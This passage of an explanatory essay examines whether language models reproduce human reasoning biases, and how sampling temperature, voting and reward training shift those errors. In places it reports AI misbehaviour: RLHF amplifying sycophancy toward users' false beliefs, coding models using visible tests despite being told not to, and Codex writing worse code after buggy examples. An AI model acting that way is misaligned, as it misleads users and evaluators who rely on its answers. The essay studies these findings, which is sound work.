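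Kraishan also varied how much the models could reason before answering. According to one influential account, human bias comes from fast, intuitive judgement, and slow deliberation can correct it. If models shared that weakness, more reasoning should help, but none of them became reliably less biased as it reasoned more. GPT-5.1 used only about 117 tokens whatever limit Kraishan requested, and even the models that reasoned most averaged about 1,600, so the results don't show what much longer deliberation would do. Telling the models to repeat every number in the question before answering slightly reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, though with so few scenarios this could be chance.

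Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found preferences much closer to people's. They gave twelve models six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, mostly classics from psychology, and collected 100 answers to each. In one preference question, you first receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. You then receive $2,000 instead and choose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. Both times the choice is between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the sure option in the first case and the gamble in the second.

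The table shows how the largest models did. A question counts towards a column if more than half of a model's answers to it were of that kind.

| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers (of 6) | Belief questions with mostly rational answers (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Older and smaller models generally had less human-like preferences and less rational beliefs. Gemini 1.0 Pro, for instance, answered only two of the ten belief questions correctly. Bini and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that training on human ratings makes a model's preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power help it answer probability questions correctly. They found that telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor made its answers only modestly more rational. If the models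 were just playing a human role, one might expect this instruction to change their answers more.

These results don't strictly contradict Kraishan's, because the two studies used different questions and the models that Bini and colleagues call advanced are several generations older than today's. Together, the studies make it hard to defend any general claim that models have human biases, or that they don't.

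### The conjunction fallacy in GPT-5

Jhang cites figures showing that GPT-5 committed the conjunction fallacy in 18.8% of judgements and people in 58.5%. Both figures come from *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026), and neither is based on the Linda problem. The human answers are from an earlier study, conducted shortly before the 2020 presidential election, in which Americans judged how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states and combinations of states.

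Imannezhad and colleagues had GPT-5 play 553 of these participants, matching each one's age, gender, education and home state. Like the participants, it gave 78 probabilities per session, with instructions to report first impressions and to answer as if the result were still unknown. A judgement counted as a fallacy if it gave a combination, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Michigan, a higher probability than at least one of its parts.

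GPT-5's errors were milder as well as rarer. People rated the combination above both of its parts in 37% of their fallacies, compared with 0.5% for GPT-5. When people estimated the two candidates' chances in a single state, the sum was off from 100% by about 25 points on average, while GPT-5's estimates almost always added up to exactly 100%.

Some of people's 58.5% is probably noise, because an excess of a single point counts as a fallacy, and a person who is careless with the slider can commit one without any tendency to overrate combinations. The 18.8% is GPT-5's rate when it plays an ordinary person giving a first impression, and users may see a different rate. GPT-5 had probably also learned who won.

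Even the errors that remained may not be copied from people. The simulated participants who committed more conjunction fallacies also committed more disjunction fallacies, in which "A or B" is rated less probable than A or B alone. The correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.03 among the real participants. Imannezhad and colleagues take this as a sign that a single process produces both errors in GPT-5. Noise in people's answers could hide a link between their errors, but probably not one this strong.

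### Questions the models have seen before

Much of this evidence is weaker because the models' training data probably included the Linda problem and other famous test questions, along with the correct answers and the usual mistakes. A model that answers the Linda problem correctly may be able to apply the conjunction rule, or it may only have memorized the answer. Wrong answers are also ambiguous, since they may come from the human habit or only from text reporting that people usually choose the feminist bank teller.

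Researchers worried from the start that the original test problems might have been common in the training text, which is partly why *Humans in Humans Out* (2023) reworded some of its 61 problems. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's tests, Bard named the Linda problem in all ten runs. GPT-4 named the Monty Hall problem in nine of ten runs with the classic wording, but never with the easier version. Naming a puzzle didn't guarantee a right answer, and a model can have memorised a puzzle without naming it.

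*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading a test with a famous question can be. The study tested Jev, a specialised model that returns a choice and its probabilities instead of writing text. Jev was right in all 500 trials of a classic conjunction problem. On an adapted version, with a different occupation and activist group, it was wrong in all 500, and its average confidence in the wrong answer was over 94%. The researchers then wrote 30 more problems. Jev was wrong in 54% of trials overall, always wrong on nine of the problems and always right on eleven.

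They don't claim that Jev had memorised the classic question. Other differences in wording may have mattered, since just reversing the order of the two options changed its accuracy on some problems from 0% to 100%. But anyone who had tested Jev only on the classic question would have concluded that it never commits the conjunction fallacy.

Familiarity might also explain part of what Bini and colleagues found. Textbooks firmly present one answer to a probability question as correct, but when they discuss a choice between gambles, they are more likely to focus on what most people choose. A model that had absorbed these discussions would look rational in its beliefs and human in its preferences, whatever its own habits were. New questions could test this possibility.

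Jhang wrote questions to test whether recent models, including GPT-6.1, break the conjunction rule. One describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide, and asks how likely he is to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 answered 2%. This breaks the rule if the model gives a probability below 2% that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck. Jhang asked for the probabilities both in separate conversations and all at once, since a model can more easily give consistent answers when the statements appear together.

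### Copied, exaggerated, reversed and peculiar errors

It helps to sort errors by how they compare with people's, because each kind supports a different view of what the model did wrong.

| Kind of error | Compared with people | Example | View it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | Same direction, similar rate, learned from human text | GPT-3 repeating the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack | Copying human error is success |
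| Exaggerated | Same direction, higher rate | ChatGPT choosing the artist who likes to read in 18 of 20 trials | Logic and probability set the standard |
| Reversed | Opposite direction | Recent models' framing scores | Logic and probability set the standard |
| Peculiar to models | No human counterpart | Bard finding that it needs two letters and answering with one | Logic and probability, or fit to the training environment |

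The defence from imitation works only if the models' errors are copied from people. Copied errors also fit the view that a base model is arational, since a model can accurately imitate a mistaken speaker without holding any mistaken belief. But they undercut Thorstad's argument from the agreement between people and models, which depends on the two being independent.

When a model exaggerates a human error, its answer breaks the rules of probability and also fails as an imitation of people. The exaggeration might come from a low temperature or later training rather than from the base model, but the user still gets an answer that too few people would give.

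The view that biases are reasonable inferences is especially hard to defend when models err in the opposite direction from people. If hints in the wording make it sensible for people to shift their answers one way, it can't easily be sensible for models to shift theirs the other way on the same wording. Someone defending the view would have to show that the models read the scenario differently, or that their answer was correct, as it may have been for loss aversion.

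Errors peculiar to the models can't be copied from people, but the ecological view can explain some of them. For example, GPT-4 has trouble with rare ciphers, a difficulty few people would share.

A model can also make a human error less than people do. GPT-5 did so with the election, and Jev did with anchoring. When Imperatrice and colleagues mentioned an irrelevant roll of two dice, raising the total from 3 to 9 lengthened the prison sentence Jev recommended by about 0.3 months. The same change had lengthened the sentences recommended by experienced legal professionals by about 2.5 months. Jev's scale ran only from three to nine months, which may have limited the effect on its answers. Erring less than people makes a model a less accurate imitation of them, but most users would welcome the difference.

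Copied errors are the hardest to identify with confidence. A model could err in the same direction as people, and even at the same rate, for some other reason. A convincing test would ask people and a base model the same newly written questions, then change how often the error appears in the training text and see whether the model's error rate rises and falls with it.

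## What later training does to the target of imitation

Even if a base model reproduces a human error exactly as often as people make it, users might see that error more or less often. Sampling settings determine how closely replies follow the model's learned probabilities, and post-training changes those probabilities. Either can make a model that reproduces the full range of human answers give a single answer nearly every time, whether the most common one or the one that earned the most reward.

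### Lowering the temperature

Temperature isn't part of training, but lowering it is the simplest way to turn imitation into something else. Squaring the probabilities at a temperature of 0.5, as in the Linda example, is one case of a general rule for any temperature T:

new p(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

Suppose 70% of people get a question wrong, and a base model matches that error rate. At a temperature of 0.5, the model's error rate rises to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%, and at 0.25 it rises to about 97%. If 70% of people got the question right instead, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would cut the model's error rate from 30% to about 16%.

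The formula favours common answers, so its effect on accuracy depends on whether the people who are wrong give the same wrong answer. The table compares two questions that 40% of people answer correctly. The other 60% divide evenly among six wrong answers on one question and all give the same wrong answer on the other.

| Temperature | Correct replies if errors are scattered | Correct replies if everyone makes the same error |
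|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |

The calculation is more complicated for answers longer than one token, because the software applies the temperature to each token in turn. Suppose 40% of people answer the Linda question with "Bank teller", 25% with "She is a bank teller" and 35% with "She is a feminist bank teller". The first two answers are correct, so 65% of people are right. But 60% of people begin with "She", so at a temperature near zero the model does too. Most of the people who begin that way choose the feminist bank teller, so the model gives the wrong answer almost every time.

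### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used this effect to explain how an imitator can outperform everyone it imitates. They consider a group of experts, each equally likely to have produced any given example, and a model that has learned the group's combined behaviour perfectly. At a temperature of 1, the model's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, and an average can't be higher than the best expert's score. A perfect imitator therefore never beats the best expert. (They note that this might change if some experts were more likely than others to supply the examples they were good at.)

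If the model would beat every expert by always giving its most probable answer, it also beats them at a low enough temperature. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model can beat every expert this way in two simple cases. In one, a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. In the other, each expert knows a different part of the subject and guesses elsewhere. Lowering the temperature in effect takes a vote among the experts, and because the guesses are spread across different answers, the knowledgeable expert's answer gets the most votes.

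To test this, researchers trained small language models on records of online chess games, including only players below a certain rating. The records contained the moves and results, but not the board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 reached a rating of about 1,500. The models outperformed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures.

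Most of the improvement came from a few positions. In games by the weakest model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. One would expect this if weak players play reasonably well until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, didn't surpass them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues found that moves in common positions varied less in its training games, and suggest that there was too little disagreement for a vote to help. On their account, a player rated 1,000 resembles a stronger player who makes random slips, but one rated 1,500 doesn't. Many of the mistakes that remain at that level may be ones that most such players make. The researchers also stress that a vote only removes errors,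 and that their results aren't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

Cognitive biases are systematic by definition. If most writers in some context share a bias, sampling at a low temperature will remove their occasional slips and make the bias nearly universal in the model's output.

Developers also use explicit voting, in which they sample several answers from a model and return the most common one. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested this with two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions, using 64 answers to each. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. Yet voting made a correct answer less likely on 56.6% of the questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. The averages still rose because voting produced large gains on a minority of questions. Voting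 can hurt because, if a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong one 40% of the time, a large enough vote will almost always be wrong.

Polling different models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Neither experiment compared the models' most common wrong answers with people's, so the shared errors may not be human ones. But voting has the same effect on shared errors whatever their cause.

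### Rewarding some answers and penalising change

Training on rewards changes the model itself. A developer who simply maximized the average reward would end up with a model that gave only the highest-scoring answer to each question. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even with a perfect measure of what people want. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

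score = average reward − β × divergence from the base model

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the new model's probabilities and the base model's. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The score is highest when each answer's probability is proportional to

base probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the base model is right 30% of the time, the right answer gets a reward of 1, the wrong answer gets 0, and β is 0.5. Then exp(1 / 0.5) is about 7.39, so the right answer's weight is 0.3 × 7.39, or 2.22, while the wrong answer's weight stays at 0.7. The right answer's share is 2.22 / 2.92, or about 76%. The table shows why the optimal share is no higher than this.

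| Chance of the right answer | Average reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (the base model) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 76% | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Now suppose the raters make the same mistake as the writers, so the wrong answer gets the reward of 1. Its weight becomes 0.7 × 7.39, or 5.17, against 0.3 for the right answer, and the error rate rises from 70% to about 95%.

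Temperature raises the odds between two answers to a power, so the more common answer always gains. A reward instead multiplies the odds by a factor that doesn't depend on how common each answer was. If the correct answer is the one rewarded, it can become the usual answer even if it was rare, as in the first example.

These figures describe the ideal result, which real training only approximates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice an explicit penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training early, which also keeps the model close to where it started.

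### How raters' mistakes enter the reward

A program can check the answer to a sum, but for many questions the reward has to come from people's judgements. Raters usually compare two responses, and developers train a second model to assign scores that would explain their choices. In the standard version of this method, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

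A difference of 1 in reward corresponds to a preference of about 73%, so raters would only need to prefer the common error in about 73% of comparisons to produce the difference in the example above. The model would then make the error 95% of the time, which is more often than the writers made it or the raters preferred it. Over a quarter of the raters' judgements favoured the right answer, but they only reduced the size of the reward for the wrong one.

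Raters' errors are much like the chess players' errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that independent errors shrink when developers pool many judgements, but a systematic error can carry over into the reward and then into the model's answers. Nobody has yet measured how large this effect is in real systems.

Raters may also favour familiar text for its own sake. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they tend to prefer responses that the base model already gives high probability, even when the responses are equally correct. Suppose raters have no view about which answer is right, but the reward includes a bonus of β times the logarithm of each answer's base probability. Under the formula, the best model then squares the base probabilities, exactly as a temperature of 0.5 does, and the 70% error becomes an 84%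 error. If β is 0.5, raters need to choose the more common answer in only about 60% of comparisons to produce this effect.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training on people's ratings, increases sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's false belief. If the penalty for departing from the original model is strong, so that the model changes little, sycophancy increases when agreeable responses get higher rewards on average than corrections. With a weaker penalty, the change depends on the average of exp(reward / β), where β is the penalty's strength. A few agreeable responses with very high rewards can dominate that average, so sycophancy can increase even if corrections get higher rewards on average.

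The result also depends on how often the base model makes the error. In the earlier example, a reward of 1 raised the error rate from 70% to 95%. The same reward would raise a 1% error rate to only about 7%. Raters therefore do most to entrench mistakes that are already fairly common in the model's predictions, and it will often have learned these from people.

### Predicting what people do in games

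If post-training replaces the spread of human answers with the answers that earn rewards, a post-trained model should be worse at predicting people. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested this with 120 pairs of open models, each pairing a base model with a post-trained model from the same developer. The main test used 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In some games, two players bargained over a sum of money or haggled over a price. In another, a buyer decided whether to trust a seller's descriptions. In the rest, two players repeatedly played either the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray, or the Battle of the Sexes, in which the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

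The researchers gave each model the record of a game up to a person's decision and took the probabilities it assigned to the possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject". They then calculated how strongly these probabilities correlated with what people did. They ran the same comparison on two other datasets, one of games played only once and one of choices between lotteries.

| Decisions | Pairs in which the base model predicted better | Pairs in which the post-trained model predicted better |
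|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the repeated games, base models won 213 of 235 comparisons with post-trained models. They still won about five times as often when both models in a pair received identical prompts, so differences in prompt format don't explain the result. Base models also won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation when the prompt asked what a human would do, so the post-trained models didn't lose just because nobody had asked them for a prediction.

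The advantage depended on what had already happened in the game. In the first round of bargaining, post-trained models predicted better in 61 pairs and base models in 32. From the second round on, base models predicted better in 82 pairs and post-trained models in 4. A first offer may look like a textbook exercise, but by the third offer a player may be annoyed enough to refuse a decent sum to punish an earlier insulting offer.

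Shapira and colleagues call this pattern a normative bias: post-training shifts a model's predictions towards what people approve of or what theory recommends, and away from what people do. For the one-shot games, they compared predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.28 for base models' predictions and 0.41 for post-trained models' predictions. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with it, so moving towards the theory improved the predictions.

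The explanation combines two kinds of norm that can conflict. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, but a rater looking for fair and cooperative behaviour would presumably prefer that they cooperate. Shapira and colleagues didn't measure what raters reward, so their results fit the idea that raters' approval causes the shift but don't test it directly. One-shot games are also very familiar, and Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-training may strengthen textbook answers to familiar problems.

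The number of wins doesn't measure the size of the difference. The typical gap in correlation was large in negotiation, between 0.35 and 0.43, but only 0.04 to 0.11 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes. Correlation also doesn't measure how closely a model matches human frequencies. A model that put every chance of acceptance 20 points too high would get the same correlation as one that was exactly right. So base models may still have imitated people poorly, even though they predicted them better.

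Most people in the repeated games didn't know they were playing against language models, but all of them were, and they might have treated human opponents differently. The comparison also covers only models whose base versions are public. The experiment measured how well models predict people's behavior, which isn't what post-trained assistants are usually used for. A model that predicts bargaining badly doesn't necessarily bargain badly or reason badly about other things.

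### Reasoning and the pull towards expected value

The lottery result is compatible with the finding of Liu and colleagues that post-trained models predict people's choices between gambles as if people nearly always took the higher expected value, because a model can predict better than its base version and still make people look too rational. The methods also differed. Shapira and colleagues read the probabilities directly, while the excessive rationality in Liu and colleagues' study was strongest when models reasoned step by step.

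When the models reasoned this way, their predictions also stopped varying. Liu and colleagues checked 1,000 decisions at a temperature of 0.7 and got the same answer every time they repeated a question. A model that always gives the same answer can't reproduce a 60–40 split in people's choices. For GPT-4-Turbo, reasoning slightly improved the correlation with people's choices but raised the average squared error from 0.14 to 0.16.

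Liu and colleagues found that the models inferred other people's preferences much as humans do. They gave models descriptions of someone's choices, asked what that person preferred, and compared the answers with people's answers from an earlier psychology experiment. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. People also tend to assume that others choose rationally, even though they often don't do so themselves. This could make it hard for raters to notice that a simulated person is too rational, because someone who always makes the sensible choice may look realistic to them. The experiments didn't include base models, so they can't show how much of the assumption comes from post-training.

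Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested models on four axioms that together imply that a chooser maximizes expected utility:

- Completeness requires a chooser to be able to compare any two options. The researchers asked each question twice, with the options in a different order, and counted a changed answer as a violation.
- Transitivity requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.
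- Continuity requires that some mixture of a better and a worse outcome be exactly as good as one in between. The models chose between a certain $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rose from 0% to 100%. They should have switched only once.
- Independence requires that adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options leave the preference unchanged.

Models that reasoned before answering obeyed the axioms more consistently than models that didn't. They were partly following instructions, since the prompts for the continuity and independence axioms told the models to maximize their money. But the reasoning models also tended to maximize expected value in later tasks that gave them no goal. One small model, Qwen3-4B, switched from a guaranteed sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher, and showed little sign of loss aversion.

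Some of the models' other choices fitted neither the theory nor human behaviour. People usually ask more to sell a mug they own than they would pay to buy it, but the models set lower selling prices than buying prices. Tak and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may have taught them to charge a fair price. Most models almost always avoided gambles with unknown odds, which people do much less consistently. Qwen3-4B needed less compensation for a long delay than for a short one, although a larger version did not.

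A model can outperform people by behaving differently from them. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five post-trained models with 360 people on three psychological tests. In one test, a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players bet on the colour of that box. People bet cautiously when the boxes were split 6 to 4 and much more when they were split 9 to 1. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% of what they could at every split, and earned the most. Betting heavily whenever the odds are favourable maximizes expected winnings if a winning bet pays as much as a losing one costs. But a model that bets this way would simulate a cautious person poorly, and would put that person's savings in danger if it managed them.

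### Probabilities that add up to too much

Post-training doesn't push every model towards coherence, as a test of forecasts shows. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked models how likely some venture was to succeed and, separately, how likely it was to fail. They scored the answers, in percentages, as

skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

They call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. On this measure, 14 of 16 recent models were optimistic, and the exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. But the score is the sum of the percentages a model gives to success and to failure, minus 100. A model that gave success a 40% chance and failure a 75% chance would score +15 and count as optimistic, although it gave failure the higher probability. The score shows whether a model's probabilities for two opposite outcomes add up to more or less than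 100%, either of which is incoherent, but not which outcome it rated more likely.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven base models with their post-trained versions. The average score fell in all five pairs from the Qwen family and rose in all four from the Llama family. It moved closer to zero in only five of the eleven pairs. Qwen3-14B's score went from +16.1 to −0.1, so after post-training its two probabilities added up to almost exactly 100% on average. Llama-3.1-8B's score went from +1.9 to +21.9, although its base version gave usable answers only about 60% of the time. Cho and Koshiyama suspect that the families differ because of what each developer rewards, but they haven't tested this.

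Post-trained models also did much better on some rules of probability than on others. Five of them broke the conjunction rule in at most 10% of tests. But when the evidence for an outcome became stronger in steps, their estimates moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of cases. No people took the tests, so the results don't show whether these models are more coherent than the people whose text they learned from.

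### Is a post-trained model still an imitator?

The reward formula can be used to defend the view that the model still predicts text after later training. Korbak and colleagues show that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In the first example, the base model's odds in favour of the right answer are 3 to 7. The reward multiplies them by 7.39, which makes them about 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76%. One could say that the model now predicts what someone would write given that the answer is likely to earn a high reward.

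This is a fair description of the mathematics, but it no longer excuses the errors as imitation. A base model that errs 70% of the time errs as often as the writers it imitates. The model that errs 95% of the time may be doing what its training rewarded, but it matches neither those writers nor the raters, who preferred the error in 73% of comparisons. The 95% figure also depends on β, which developers choose. If they had chosen 0.25 instead of 0.5, it would have been about 99%.

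The excuse of imitation fails for a different reason when training rewards the right answer. The model that is right 76% of the time still makes errors because the penalty keeps it close to the base model, and it may have learned all of those errors from people. But it imitates people less closely than the base model, which was right 70% of the time, as people were, and the developer has chosen correctness as the standard. The remaining errors are still errors by that standard, even though human text explains where they came from.

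Part of the excuse still holds, because the formula keeps the base model's odds between any two equally rewarded answers. If raters cared only about politeness, and the right and wrong answers were equally polite, the model would go on making the error 70% of the time. Training would have optimized its manners while leaving it to imitate people in its reasoning. So a single model can imitate people in some of its answers and not in others, whether or not post-training has given it beliefs.

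To find out which kind of error a model has made, researchers would need to ask people, the base model and the post-trained model the same question. An error that all three make equally often is probably left over from imitation, but one that becomes much more common after post-training is not, even if people make it too. For most commercial assistants, only the developer can run this comparison, because the base models aren't public.

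## How to specify what a correct answer is

A developer could find out where an error came from by comparing answers from people, a base model and its post-trained version, but would still have to decide which answers count as errors. On one view, that depends on what someone is using the model for. So the same answer can be right for one user and wrong for another, and nobody can grade it without knowing what the user wanted.

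### Codex and the buggy examples

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave an early statement of this view in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They thought that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, was better described as trying to continue a file than as trying to help its user. If so, it should follow bad code with more bad code, even when it could write something better.

To test this, they wrote solutions with subtle bugs to 30 programming problems. The bugs were common ones, such as counting one step too few, which often let a program run normally but produce a wrong answer. They then gave Codex 158 problems, each preceded by three correct solutions to other problems, three buggy ones, or none.

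Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. With no examples, Codex also did significantly worse than after correct ones.

Chen and colleagues call a model misaligned if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, and two further conditions hold:

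- The model is capable of giving the output the user prefers.
- The model is capable of telling situations where the user wants that output from situations where the user wants the other one.

"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" counts a model as capable of a task if a better prompt or a small amount of extra training can get it to do the task, or if it can do another task that requires the same ability. Misalignment therefore doesn't include mere inability, much as TruthfulQA separated a failed multiplication from an imitative falsehood. A model that can't write a sorting program under any circumstances isn't misaligned when it fails to write one. Codex did better after correct examples, which showed that it could have written fewer bugs.

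The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Chen and colleagues assumed that a little training would teach Codex to recognise the instruction to write correct code, but they didn't report testing this. They also considered whether the buggy examples had made Codex's code worse only because they were unlike its training data. They thought this unlikely to matter much, since such bugs are common in public code.

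By this definition, a model that gives a student the common wrong answer to the Linda problem is misaligned if it can answer correctly when playing a statistics professor and can tell that the student wants the correct answer. If it makes the error in every role, it may just be bad at probability. The student gets the same wrong answer in both cases, but a different prompt may be enough to correct the first model.

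Taken literally, the definition also counts a model as misaligned if it could write a computer virus for a user but refuses, because the user would prefer a different output. Most people would want the model to refuse, so what the user wants can be only part of the standard.

### Whether newer coding models do the same

It is unclear whether today's best coding models still write worse code after reading buggy code. In a later experiment, a misleading function in the prompt lowered Codex's accuracy, but Codex was also an early model.

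Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave five models, including GPT-5 nano, 148 hard programming tasks. Some prompts included the tests used to check the code, and some of those also told the model not to use them. Without the tests, the models solved between 15.5% and 24.4% of the tasks on the first attempt. With all the tests visible, they solved between 37.2% and 54.7%, whether or not the prompt forbade using them.

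So in these models, as in Codex, the contents of the prompt outweighed an instruction about how to treat those contents. But this improved their code. Most programmers would be glad of that because they want code that works, but a teacher who wanted to see what a model could do unaided would not.

The result also doesn't clearly meet the definition of misalignment, because the models may not have been able to obey. They could write code when no tests were present, but ignoring a test they had already read is a different task, and it is difficult in the same way that ignoring exam answers is difficult for a person who has seen them.

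### One lottery question, three uses

Tests of economic choice make it easier to see why the model's use matters, because they often have no single answer that suits everyone. Tak and colleagues give the example of choosing between a guaranteed $5 and a 10% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average, but nine times out of ten it pays nothing. Suppose that 60% of the people in some population would take the $5.

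If a researcher uses a model in place of survey respondents from that population, the model should take the $5 in 60% of its replies. With two options, a simple score is the gap between the model's percentage and the population's, so a model that always gambles is off by 60 points. The test can't be applied to a single reply. Matching the overall percentage may not be enough. If older people choose the $5 more often than younger people do, the simulated older respondents should too.

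If a user instead asks the model for advice, the score should depend on the user's goals and the facts. A user who wants the most money on average should gamble, but one who needs $5 for the bus home tonight should not. Repeating the offer can also change the advice, because a user who gambled all 100 times would win about $1,000 on average, with only about a 2% chance of winning less than the guaranteed $500. How other people choose is irrelevant unless the user wants to know what is usual.

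A novelist might want to know what a nervous character would do. The answer should then be scored on fidelity to the character, and taking the $5 is probably right even though the gamble pays more on average. An answer can also fail by exaggerating the fear, for example by having a slightly nervous character refuse a 99% chance of $100 for the sake of $5. Tak and colleagues found that models never gambled when their prompts assigned them even mild fear. When the researchers instead altered a model's internal activity in a direction associated with fear, it became more cautious, but its choices still depended on how much the gamble was worth. They consider the second pattern closer to human fear, although the effect was smaller and less reliable.

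The table shows how three models would score.

| What the model does | Simulating the population | Advising someone who wants the most money on average | Playing the nervous character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gambles | Off by 60 points | Right every time | Out of character |
| Always takes the $5 | Off by 40 points | Wrong every time | In character |
| Takes the $5 in 60% of replies | Exact match | Wrong 60% of the time | In character 60% of the time |

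No model in the table passes all three tests, and none could, because the tests require different behaviour. Tak and colleagues describe a similar tension: human emotional biases may be desirable when a model simulates people, but a model that is easy to sway is a safety concern when it has to make consistent decisions. One model can serve all three users only if it changes its behaviour to suit the request.

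Some requests need two standards at once. A user selling a house may ask what to say to a buyer who has just made an insulting offer. The model has to predict how the buyer will react, including any spite, and then recommend the reply that serves the seller best. Base models were better than post-trained ones at predicting people in bargaining games, so a model that is good at recommending a reply may be worse at predicting the buyer's reaction.

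### What developers' published rules ask for

OpenAI publishes its standard for its models in the Model Spec. Language models can continue any text, but OpenAI designs its own models to play only the assistant in a conversation (OpenAI, October 2025). The standard is therefore what the assistant should do, not what somebody would be likely to write next. The Model Spec is a target, and OpenAI's released models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

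The document separates two risks that resemble the two halves of Chen and colleagues' definition. The first is that the assistant pursues the wrong goal, for instance by deleting all of a user's files when asked to clean up the desktop. The second is that it understands the task but makes a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. OpenAI's remedies for mistakes include expressing uncertainty and trying to avoid errors of fact and reasoning, with no exception for errors that people commonly make.

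OpenAI also ranks its rules by who can override them. Users can't override the top rules, and they can override "user-level" defaults only by asking explicitly. Rules called guidelines can be overridden by just a hint in the context. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly permits swearing. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the levels in an earlier version, where "Do not lie" and "Avoid factual, reasoning, and formatting errors" were user-level defaults and "Express uncertainty" was a guideline.

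If those levels still apply, they fit the lottery example well. A request for a story about an overconfident gambler would be enough for the assistant to write it without hedging every line. A psychologist who wanted the assistant to reproduce people's reasoning errors would have to ask for them. Without such a request, the assistant should try to answer correctly.

OpenAI has since revised the rules several times. Its *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The rule on premises applies to questions that assume a myth, as some in TruthfulQA do.

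Anthropic calls its published rules for Claude a constitution. According to the encyclopedia article *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, the first version appeared in May 2023 and drew its principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. This standard is also normative, because documents like the Universal Declaration set out how people ought to behave rather than how they usually do.

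To test a model against rules like these, someone has to turn them into scores. This can go wrong with the rule about uncertainty, because "calibrated" has two meanings, and a model can score very well on one and very badly on the other. A text predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people write each answer, right or wrong. An adviser is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are true 70% of the time.

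### Why "copy people, minus their biases" is incomplete

Training a model to write as people do except where they are biased is less simple than it may seem, because someone must first list the biases and decide what should replace them.

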